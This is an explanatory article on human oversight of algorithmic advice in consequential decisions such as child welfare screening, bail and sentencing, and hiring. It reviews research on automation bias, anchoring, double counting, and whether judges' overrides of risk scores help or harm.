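# Human-in-the-loop oversight and human judgement in consequential decisions about individuals

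## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop when decisions are made about people?

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person must approve, change or reject a computer system's output before it affects someone. Employers, courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and schools use it for consequential decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly serious effect on an individual. The system supplies automated advice, which may be a score, a rank, a label, a recommendation or a written summary, and a person formally makes the decision. This makes sense only if the person adds something the system lacks, and much of the research on the subject is about whether that happens.

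One ordinary example is the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which a teacher might call when worried about a pupil. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how screening staff then question the caller, check what the department's database already holds on the family, and assess the risk of harm to the child. They also look at a risk score during this assessment.

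According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the file behind the score contains hundreds of data elements on the children and adults connected with the report, including criminal history and earlier dealings with child welfare, and workers struggle to use it systematically in each case. The county therefore introduced a tool that condenses the records into one number, which reflects the likelihood that the children will experience adverse child welfare outcomes in the months after the call. County guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores. Suppose this family's score is high but not among the highest. The worker weighs it against what the teacher said, decides to investigate, and signs, and an official later visits the family's home.

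### Where a person can stand

Other people had already shaped the decision before the worker answered the phone. Analysts and officials chose which records to feed the model, which outcome it should predict, and how high a score must be before the guidelines urge an investigation. Designers also decided what the worker sees. In the tool shown in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the screen displays a score for every child on the report (16, 15 and 17 in the example) and emphasises the highest at the top left, where the eye lands first. A chart underneath gives the chance, at each score, that a child will enter foster care within two years. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins at this early stage, when designers turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. A worker who thinks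 foster care is a poor measure of danger can resist that choice of outcome only in individual cases.

Later, a manager may review the month's figures and notice that staff are closing many high-scoring cases without a visit. She can retrain the staff or ask for a different threshold, but she cannot undo visits that have already taken place. If a parent complains, a reviewer may reopen the file. That reviewer is the last to see the case but probably has the best view of it, because the family has finally given its side.

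People use "human in the loop" to describe several different arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a person "in" the loop, who approves each decision, a person "on" the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over" the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Having a person approve each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest. Reviewing aggregate performance can handle large volumes but detects harm to an individual late. A reviewer who handles complaints does not clearly fit any of these roles.

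Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the prepositions with a causal test, which asks whether the decision would still take effect if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if it would but she could have stopped it. The Allegheny worker is a gate, since no investigation opens without her. If the county instead opened investigations automatically above a certain score unless staff cancelled them, she would be a switch, with the same screen and perhaps the same job title. The test's great merit is that an outsider can check the answer. Its limit, as Baum and Laux point out, is that someone who clicks "approve" on everything still counts as a gate. They think that a well-prepared supervisor acting as a switch may protect people better than a gatekeeper who approves cases without scrutiny.

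The word "loop" can mislead. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to engineering, where a sensor feeds a controller, the controller moves a machine, and a human supervisor can join the circuit. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to act. An organisation that advertises a human in the loop may mean either. Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor for decision systems. That may be hopeless because so many people now use it, but they are right to distrust the phrase as a reassurance.

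### Authority, judgement and responsibility

Even when the human's position in the loop is settled, the phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between three things that an organisation can assign to different people. Authority is the power to bring about an outcome. Judgement is the work of reaching a view on the case. Responsibility is having to explain the decision afterwards and take the blame if it was wrong.

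A human in the loop can recognise that a decision is wrong but lack the practical authority to change it. Polish employment offices, for example, used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had formal power to change the category, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to step in.

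The reverse also happens, when a caseworker has full authority but reads only the score. It is harder to establish whether she exercised judgement than whether she had authority, because judgement leaves less evidence. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could in principle have reached the same view independently. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the evidence and the law could have done so. They contrast this judge with a hospital clinician who has worked with an automated warning system for so long that its model of risk has changed her sense of which patients are in danger. She may overrule a particular alert and still be thinking in the system's terms. The Allegheny worker falls between the two. She can form her own opinion of the phone call, but she cannot work through hundreds of data elements in her head, so she trusts the score for that part of the evidence.

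*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition for responsibility called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour can be followed back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who can neither understand nor influence that behaviour fails the condition, even if the organisation clearly names him as the person in charge. A signature can easily assign responsibility to someone who had little understanding or influence.

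### Discretion and discernment

Discretion is the room that rules and superiors leave a decision-maker to choose between outcomes. The classic account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges through whom most citizens deal with the state. They decide whom to arrest, whom to suspend from school and who receives a suspended sentence. Lipsky argues that together these decisions effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

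Lipsky thought that tighter rules mostly could not solve this. Welfare regulations were already so long, and changed so often, that staff could consistently follow only the most basic of them. Police face situations too complicated for a script. And the public wants officials to respond to the person in front of them, which calls for "sensitive observation and judgment" that no programmed format can supply. He added that discretion also persists because it lets staff think better of themselves and persuades clients that their welfare depends on the person behind the desk.

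Two of his cases show how officials regain discretion after reformers remove it. Officials used it for mercy in New York and to preserve segregation in Boston. New York State imposed severe mandatory sentences on drug dealers, and addicts on methadone who had occasionally sold a dose faced life imprisonment under the law. The New York district attorney charged them with lesser crimes instead. In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its housing projects by race, under which applicants would receive offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to keep favouring the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally served, so they told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and located those applicants' files while other files stayed lost.

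Lipsky also describes officials who had too many clients and too little time to give each person full attention. Whatever their training had taught them about individual need, they sorted people into types and developed routines for each type. Automated advice usually arrives in offices that already work this way, although debates about algorithms tend to assume that officials considered each person carefully before scores were introduced.

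People can be given discretion under a rule, but using it well takes discernment, the ability to see what matters in one person's case, including what no record or score contains. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a few general traits that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible who learns this abandons the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

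*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law governs such arrangements, gives a similar medical example. A system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. That estimate does not hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. In the hotline case, the teacher might mention that the man whose criminal record dominates the file left the household in the spring.

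These examples are persuasive because the missing fact is certain and obviously bears on the outcome. Most reasons for departing from a score are weaker. A worker's impression that a mother "seemed evasive" may be discernment or a prejudice about mothers of a certain kind, and the two can feel identical to the worker. Crootof and colleagues warn that tailoring decisions to each case is easy to take too far, because every case differs from every other in some way, and officials who adjust for all the differences lose the benefit of treating like cases alike. Meehl's example shows that a human can know something decisive that the formula lacks. How often this happens in a hotline office, and how often workers merely believe it has, are empirical questions.

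### What review is for

Policymakers who require a human reviewer rarely say what they want the reviewer to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, including slowing a process down and preserving somebody's job. For decisions about individuals, the four most important expectations are that the reviewer will catch errors, fit the decision to the person, give reasons, and answer for the result.

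Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored, charged those who did not reply, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found an error rate of 93 percent in these cases and 44 percent in cases where a human reviewer had taken part. The comparison is rough, since the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that review helped a good deal but that reviewers still let through many false accusations. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed to human involvement in every finding of fraud, a safeguard that the cases with the 44 percent error rate already had.

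Discernment means fitting the decision to the person, and it can conflict with consistency. Reasons matter because people can contest a decision only on grounds they know. A parent can dispute a statement that the teacher reported bruises, but she has no comparable way to dispute a score of 17. Answering for the result means that the family, a court or a superior can hold somebody to account for what happened. A reviewer may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a reviewer who corrects many mistakes on instinct may be unable to explain any of the corrections, and one who writes careful reasons may have settled on the system's answer before she began writing.

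A common worry is that human review becomes nominal, meaning that it takes place on paper but could not realistically change the decision. Substantive review requires a person who examines the case, could reach a different result and has the power to impose it. European data protection law draws a similar distinction based on whether human involvement was meaningful. Review can become nominal through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even against other evidence, which has been studied extensively in experiments. It can also become nominal when reviewers lack time. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a Colorado county where a team of child welfare screeners typically reached a decision after one to two minutes of discussion. The researchers observed that team working without the algorithm, so the algorithm did not cause the hurry.

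Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies whom Wilson and colleagues quote, thinks that nominal human review is harmful because it lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the damage. If he is right, a reviewer's signature can leave the person affected worse off than an openly automated decision would, because everyone else has stopped checking for errors.

The rate of overrides, meaning final decisions that depart from the automated advice, shows little on its own about whether human oversight works. In Durham, England, police officers frequently followed the recommendations of a tool that classed suspects by their risk of reoffending, and the EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias. But attentive officers with an accurate tool would also agree with it most of the time. Researchers need to know whether people depart from the advice when it is wrong.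 To find out, they have to compare the final decisions with what the system would have done alone and with what the staff would have done unaided. They can also add seeded cases, which are test files with a known error, and see who notices. They also need to find out how the last employee who rejected the system's advice was treated.

In child protection, even checking decisions against later outcomes is difficult. If the measure is whether a child later enters foster care, officials partly determine the result used to judge their own decisions. If nobody investigates a family, harm to the child may never come to light, and the decision to close the case will look correct. A fair test would need outcomes that the agency does not control, such as injuries that a hospital records.

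## How does a score or recommendation change the judgement of the person who sees it?

Experiments avoid much of the difficulty agencies have in checking their own decisions. A researcher can take old cases with recorded outcomes, randomly choose who sees the automated advice, and compare the answers. Green and Chen (2019) did this in *Disparate Interactions* with pretrial release, the American courts' decision on whether an arrested person may go home before trial.

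The researchers built a statistical risk score from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released. Of these defendants, 29.8 percent later missed a court date or were arrested again. The score used five facts: age, type of offence, and the number of earlier arrests, convictions and failures to appear. When one defendant broke the terms of release and another did not, the model scored the first one higher about two times in three. Tools in American courts perform about as well.

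In June 2018, 554 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read 25 short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of release. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. Workers earned more for accurate estimates, which were graded on a scale where perfect answers get 1 and answering "50 percent" every time gets 0.75. Seeing the score raised participants' average from 0.756 to 0.786, but the score alone reached 0.807. It also made participants less likely to rate defendants who kept to the terms as probable violators. They made this mistake in 17.7 percent of such cases without the score and 14.8 percent with it, compared with 10.1 percent for the score alone.

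The advice helped, but most people who saw the score would have done better to copy it. Only 23.7 percent of them beat it over their 25 cases. The differences are small, though. If the sampled defendants broke the terms as often as the full group did, someone who answered "30 percent" every time would have averaged about 0.79, slightly more than the participants who saw the score.

### Anchoring on a number

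Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to shift towards a number they have already seen. A worker who would have guessed 30 sees a score of 70, starts from there, and adjusts down until the answer seems defensible, usually stopping well above 30. Some of this shift is reasonable, because a decent score is evidence. It becomes a fault when her estimate shifts further towards the score than the score's quality justifies.

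Of the participants who had seen the score, 156 described how they used it. About half took it as a baseline, and 37 percent said they formed their own judgement and then brought in the score. These two groups did equally well. The ten people who copied the score did best, and the nine who ignored it did worst. People picked their own strategies and described them from memory, so this is weak evidence about which strategy works. It does suggest that people commonly anchor on a score, in the literal sense of starting from it.

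Psychologists measure the pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a worker first puts the risk at 30, then sees advice of 70 and settles on 58, she has moved 28 of a possible 40 points, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.7. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. Green and Chen's participants gave only one estimate per defendant, so the researchers used a similar measure, with the average estimate of people who had not seen the score as the starting point. The average weight was 0.61, which means that participants relied on the score more than on their own judgement.

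The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the two are 2 points apart, a random change of 1 point towards the advice counts as a weight of 0.5. Green and Chen therefore excluded the 112 of their 500 defendants for whom the gap was under 5 points. An average can also mislead, because 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the score or that half the group copied it and half ignored it.

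Nor does a weight of 0.61 show, taken alone, that people relied on the score too much. Suppose that the person's errors and the tool's errors are unrelated and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. The weight that makes the final estimate most accurate on average is then

best weight on the advice = Vp / (Vp + Vt)

where Vp and Vt are the average squared errors of the person and the tool. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the person is typically off by 10 points and the tool by 5, it is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. When both work from the same facts, as they largely did here, their errors overlap and the less accurate party has even less to contribute, so the best weight rises further. Judged purely by accuracy, Green and Chen's participants trusted the score more than themselves and probably still not enough.

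### Counting the same fact twice

Participants matched the score exactly in 40.8 percent of their estimates. When they departed from it, they tended to give higher estimates for defendants who were young, had been in trouble often, or were charged with a violent crime. The score already reflected all of these facts. For example, a defendant might have a score of 40 percent partly because of three earlier convictions, and a participant who sees that score might raise it to 50 because of the same convictions.

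This is the reverse of Meehl's broken leg case, in which the observer knows something the formula leaves out. The two cases can feel much the same to the person adjusting the score, since in both a fact in the file seems to justify a change. She can tell them apart only if she knows what went into the score, which the number alone does not show.

Double counting also affected black and white defendants differently. Participants estimated a higher risk than the score for 30 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants, and a lower risk for 29.2 percent of black defendants and 37.2 percent of white defendants. Once Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' records and other characteristics, race was no longer a statistically significant predictor of these departures. Black defendants in the data had more prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates on average, and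 participants counted these again when the score had already included them. A reviewer could therefore produce this disparity without paying any attention to race.

### Checking less

Drawing on earlier research, Green and Chen describe two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, the person fails to notice that the system has gone wrong. In a commission error, she follows the system without considering information that contradicts it. A hotline worker makes an omission error if she closes a case because the score is low and never wonders whether the database has confused two families. She makes a commission error if she closes the case because of the score even though a teacher has described fresh bruises.

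Omission is harder to study because it often begins when someone fails to ask a question. Without a score, the worker might ring the school again to find out who now collects the child. A low score makes that call seem less worthwhile. The file doesn't show that the call was skipped, and a later reader sees a low score, a short note and a decision consistent with both. Green and Chen's experiment could not detect this reduced search, because participants received each defendant's whole profile at once and had no other information to look for. A direct test would have to make people click or phone for some of the evidence and count how often they do.

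People also defer to advice from human experts. To show that an algorithm caused a commission error, a researcher has to give one group a recommendation from the algorithm and another group the same recommendation from a person, with the same contrary evidence. If both groups follow it equally often, the error comes from how people treat advice in general, and replacing the algorithm with an experienced colleague would not prevent it.

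People also have less reason to check a system that seems reliable. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds an error if there is one. If the tool is wrong in one case out of five, the reviewer finds a mistake for every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, she works for nearly 17 hours per mistake. An employee with a full queue will check less, which is reasonable from her position, but a missed error still does serious harm to the person it affects. Green and Chen also quote earlier work on a "moral buffer" that automation can place between people and the results of their decisions, so that operators feel less responsible because the system seems to be in charge.

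Relaxing scrutiny would be less worrying if reviewers did so only with accurate systems, but Green and Chen's participants could not tell how accurate the score was. It happened to be much more accurate for some participants' 25 defendants than for others', with average results between 0.69 and 0.91 on the accuracy scale, yet participants' ratings of its accuracy bore no significant relationship to its performance. Those who were more confident in their own estimates did somewhat worse. Twenty-five cases are few for judging any forecaster, but the problem also appeared in a second study. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested several ways of presenting advice. Some improved performance, but under all conditions participants failed to adjust their reliance to how well the tool was doing.

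Participants' reports of how strongly the score had influenced them did broadly match the measured influence. It may therefore be worth recording when a caseworker says she relied heavily on a score, but her confidence in the result is a poor guide to whether she was right.

### Following advice that fits

Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it fits what one already believes about a person or group. For example, a school official might have to decide whether to renew the contracts of two teachers with similar files. The software predicts that both will perform poorly. The official accepts the prediction for the teacher from an ethnic minority, whom he half expected to struggle, but looks for reasons to doubt it for the other teacher. An auditor who examined only the software would find nothing wrong, because it made the same prediction for both.

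Green and Chen found that when the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, they moved towards it by the same proportion for black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its weight was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Because the score was only about 11 points above the unaided estimate in these cases, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. This difference of about one point was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant. It was clearly significant when they counted every estimate separately, but that method treats each participant's 25 answers as independent and so overstates the significance. The evidence is suggestive, and the effect is small unless a case is near a threshold.

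The largest of these experiments with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested people who work in human resources and banking. The job applicants and borrowers were 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money to invest and chose how much of the proceeds to return. The researchers then trained conventional machine-learning models to predict who would do well. The "generic" version strongly favoured men, and Germans to a lesser extent, and its inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out.

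Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the same experiment in more detail in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair model, and a third saw grades from the generic one. They earned money according to how well one of the applicants they had chosen had performed. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

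Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI favoured women, but the generic model turned the bias against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. With the fair model, the gender bias disappeared, but a nationality bias remained because German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants from their own country.

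Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to get the candidates they liked and followed the generic one more often when it shared their taste. Their results also allow a simpler explanation than selective adherence. A banker who prefers lending to men will often agree with a model that favours men, even if he gives its grades no extra weight for matching his preference. Selective adherence can be tested by checking whether personal preferences count for more, or less, when there is advice to accept or reject. In this experiment they counted equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. The biases in the advice and the person seem mostly to have added together. This harms applicants disfavoured by both, but it does not show that professionals used the AI as cover for their prejudices, which was one of the researchers' fears.

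### Whose file gets read

In both experiments, a person read about every applicant or defendant and saw the advice alongside the facts. Many employers use automated advice earlier, to choose which applications a person reads. For example, software ranks 300 applications and a recruiter opens the first 30. She may read those carefully and reject several, but she never opens the file of the applicant ranked 140th, so she cannot select him. She probably does not think she has made any decision about him.

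She can therefore correct only some of the ranked list's errors, because she doesn't see the others. The interview will probably reveal that a person near the top is unsuitable, but a suitable person far down the list will go unnoticed unless somebody deliberately opens a few files from the bottom.

A small bias in scores can also have a large effect on who makes the cut-off. Suppose that the 300 applicants come from two equally good groups of 150, that scores in each group follow a bell curve, and that the system marks one group down by a fifth of a standard deviation. Few people would notice so small a difference when comparing two individual scores. Yet the top 30 will include about 18 people from the favoured group and 12 from the other. Even if the recruiter then judges all 30 fairly, her job offers will reflect that ratio.

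Ji argues more broadly that systems that rank and format options make some futures look reachable and others less visible before anyone has chosen between them. This is a philosophical claim that the experiments here do not test. For ranked lists, however, the practical part is almost arithmetic, because whoever sets the number of files to be opened also decides how much of the pool gets human judgement. That number may be a software default or the length of the first page.

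### When to switch and when to hold

Weight of advice measures how far people shift their judgement towards the advice. To test whether they shift when they should, researchers can ask for a judgement before and after showing the advice, and compare both with the correct answer. They can then measure appropriate reliance with two rates: how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong.

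In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone gets 60 right and the tool gets 80 right. Both are right in 50 cases and both are wrong in 10. In 30 cases only the tool is right, so it could correct her. In the remaining 10 only she is right, so she should keep her own answer. The table shows four possible reviewers who start with these same answers.

| Reviewer | Switches when the tool is right (of 30) | Holds when the tool is wrong (of 10) | Final answers right (of 100) | Final answers that match the tool (of 100) |
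|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Copies the tool | 30 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Anna | 21 | 4 | 75 | 87 |
| Beth | 24 | 8 | 82 | 86 |

Anna does better with the tool than she would alone, but worse than the tool would alone. The same was true of Green and Chen's participants who saw the score. Only Beth's results justify having both a person and a tool. Anna overrides the tool 13 times and Beth 14, so a manager who counted overrides might reasonably conclude that they work in the same way.

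The two rates also show how demanding Beth's job is. The tool is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so she should usually give way, but she also has to pick out the ten cases in which she should not. Someone told only to "be critical of the AI" would keep their own judgement too often, while telling them to trust it would lead them to copy its answers.

Neither Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* nor the Commission's Joint Research Centre experiment can supply these rates. Participants in the first gave only one estimate for each defendant. The professionals in the second stated in advance which kinds of applicant they generally preferred, but did not choose between the applicants in a pair before seeing the AI's grades for that pair. Both experiments show that the advice shifted results for a group, but they cannot show which individuals had the right answer and gave it up.

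### Too much trust or too little

The Joint Research Centre's researchers say they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice from an algorithm, and no automation bias. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

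The Commission's own accounts of this experiment both fit the data, although they seem at first to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit behind the project, reported that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it had been designed for fairness. Each professional gave the advice little weight, but the generic model's advice was consistently biased in the same direction, and a small effect repeated over thousands of choices was enough to turn the overall results against women.

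Whether people trust a tool too much also depends on the standard used to judge their decisions. Following the generic model was both profitable and discriminatory, so a bank that measured repayments would want its staff to follow it more, while an equality regulator looking at the same decisions would want them to follow it less. The design of a study matters too. Studies that score people on accuracy will tend to find too little trust wherever the tool is more accurate than the person. Studies built around a faulty recommendation can only find people resisting it or trusting it too much, because agreeing with it never improves the decision.

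The measured effect of advice also depends on the kind of answer the task requires. Green and Chen asked for a percentage, which lets a person move part of the way towards the tool's score, whereas a person choosing between two applicants can only keep or switch their choice. For example, a recruiter might privately rate the first applicant 10 points above the second, while the tool puts the second 10 points above the first. If she gives the tool a weight of 0.4, her view of the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but she still picks the first applicant, so the researcher records that the advice had no effect. This may explain part of the difference between a weight of 0.61 in one experiment and near-indifference in the other.

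Expertise probably contributes too. The Mechanical Turk workers had no professional experience to weigh against the score, whereas the Commission's participants did the work for a living, and 44 percent had more than five years' experience. In later interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, professionals said they were better than AI at judging a case on its particulars, and they doubted that software could rate an interview at all. Some of that scepticism may be sound in their daily work, but it was of little use in this experiment, where performance meant adding up numbers and the interview consisted of answers to a questionnaire. Because the two experiments also differed in country, task and payment, it is impossible to tell how much of the contrast is due to expertise.

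The professionals also complained that they had no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Without that feedback, people base their trust in a tool on its reputation and on how they feel about computers in general. One visible mistake can then do lasting damage to that trust, since research on algorithm aversion finds that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's. A reviewer who never learns of any mistakes may instead come to rely on the tool simply because she hasn't heard of any.

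It may also matter whether people record their own judgement before they see the score. Someone who has already written down "30" has an answer to defend when the 70 appears, and may move less than someone who saw the 70 at the start. The Commission's professionals had just filled in their preferences and looked at a table of them, which may have encouraged them to stick to them. The experiment couldn't test this guess, because every group went through the same step.

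### What a vignette leaves out

Most of these findings come from vignettes, which are short written cases that participants judge on a screen. One group judged 500 defendants with the score and another judged the same defendants without it, so the score must have caused the difference between the groups. A field study cannot easily isolate the effect of the score in this way. But vignettes contain only what the researcher put in them. Participants cannot see a person cry, hear them contradict the file or learn from them that the stepfather has moved out. If discernment depends on such things, these experiments leave out most of what the human reviewer is there to contribute, and it is unsurprising that the tool usually outperforms the participants.

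Participants also faced none of the consequences that a decision-maker faces. An American judge may fear that a released defendant will commit a crime that makes the news, and that fear could make a high score much harder to override than it was for a Mechanical Turk worker who stood to lose a few cents. The job applicants in the Commission's experiment were real people who received money, but the average was less than six euros.

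Estimating a risk differs from deciding what to do about it. A judge who puts the danger at 30 percent must still decide whether that is too high. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk, summarises experiments in which participants became more averse to risk when they saw a risk assessment. A score could therefore lead judges to jail more people by making the danger more prominent, without changing their estimates of how dangerous those people are. An experiment that records only estimates would not detect this effect.

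The experiments also can't show the effects of long use. The median participant in *Disparate Interactions* finished in 12 minutes. Complacency and deskilling, if they occur, would take months of working with a system that is nearly always right. It would also take months for the opposite to happen, with an experienced caseworker learning which kinds of family the score tends to get wrong.

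## In real decisions, do people correct the system's errors?

A judge who jails a defendant against a tool's advice will probably never learn whether she was right, because a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date and has little chance to commit the crime she feared. If she releases a defendant against the tool's advice, she may find out within weeks whether she was right.

A decision determines which outcomes can be observed, which researchers call the selective labels problem. This makes a simple tally of overrides misleading. When judges override a tool to release people, some of those people miss court or commit crimes, and every failure counts against the judges. When judges override it to jail people, those people have almost no chance to do either, so the overrides look almost perfect. Employers have the same problem because they see how the people they hire perform, but not how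 rejected applicants would have performed.

### Getting round the missing outcomes

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to address this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees the automated advice. For example, a judge might handle the cases of 200 arrested people and see a risk score for a randomly chosen half of them.

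| | Score shown (100 people) | Score withheld (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then broke the terms | 14 | 18 |
| Released, kept to the terms | 56 | 52 |
| Jailed, outcome unknown | 30 | 30 |

Nobody knows how many of the 30 jailed people in each group would have kept to the terms of release. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would have kept to them. The judge released 56 of these people when she saw the score and 52 when she did not. If the total in each group is H, she needlessly jailed H − 56 people with the score and H − 52 without it. Whatever H is, showing her the score therefore prevented four needless detentions, as well as four bad releases. In groups this small, a gap of four could easily be luck, so a real trial needs many more cases.

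The method also requires that the score affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. If the judge tells a defendant that a computer rated him as dangerous, and this frightens him into coming to court, the comparison is no longer valid.

This design shows whether displaying the score improves decisions overall. To judge the overrides, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, rely on courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose one judge releases 70 of her 100 defendants. Any judge can reduce missed court dates by jailing more people, so she should be compared with a tool that also releases 70, the ones with the lowest scores. She jailed some of the tool's 70, so their outcomes are missing. These can be roughly estimated from the cases of a more lenient colleague, who got similar defendants by chance and released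 nearly everyone with a low score. If 12 of her 70 broke the terms of release and the estimate for the tool's 70 is 10, her overrides did harm. The method's weakness is that no judge releases everybody, so the researchers have to extrapolate from the lenient judges to defendants whom even they would have jailed.

### Judges who overrule the advice

Angelova and colleagues applied this method in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first in the United States to give bail judges a risk assessment. The data start in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The judges did respond to the advice, as release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. But they also frequently overrode the recommendations, for defendants with low scores as well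 as high ones.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the remaining 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

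A court administrator would struggle to pick out that 10 percent, because they overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their years of experience and politics were also similar. The one clear difference in their backgrounds was that they were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues built a second model to find out where the skilled judges got their advantage. It predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts. The skilled judges did better than this model, which suggests that they used helpful information that was not in the records. The other judges did worse than the model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently to the recorded facts and ignoring everything else they saw or heard.

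These judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They also became much more likely to detain people with low scores after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, and this did not detectably improve their results. In a survey asking judges to rank what mattered in setting bail, the less skilled judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled ones placed more on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford the bail. The survey is only suggestive, because judges may not know or admit what influences them, but it is consistent with the court records.

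This is the strongest evidence that most professionals do harm when they override the system, but also that some can tell when to override it and that this ability can be measured. The evidence comes from one city and one tool, and 10 percent of a city's bail judges may be only a few people. It also depends on an assumption about what the judges were trying to achieve.

### Overrides that serve another purpose

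In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. A sentencing judge may legitimately also consider things such as how much the offender is to blame. If she overrides high risk scores for that reason, a higher rate of reoffending does not show that she predicted badly.

Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s in sentencing for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted judges to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. These people were nearly alike, but only those below the cut-off were recommended for diversion. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or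 prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentences, although judges followed it for fewer than half of those recommended for diversion.

The researchers then compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the scores were introduced. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, while total punishment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 again reports no detectable gain in public safety.

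Judges' leniency toward young defendants is part of the explanation. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so young defendants had high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. A study of reoffending cannot show whether those overrides were errors, because that depends on whether a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 35-year-old with the same record.

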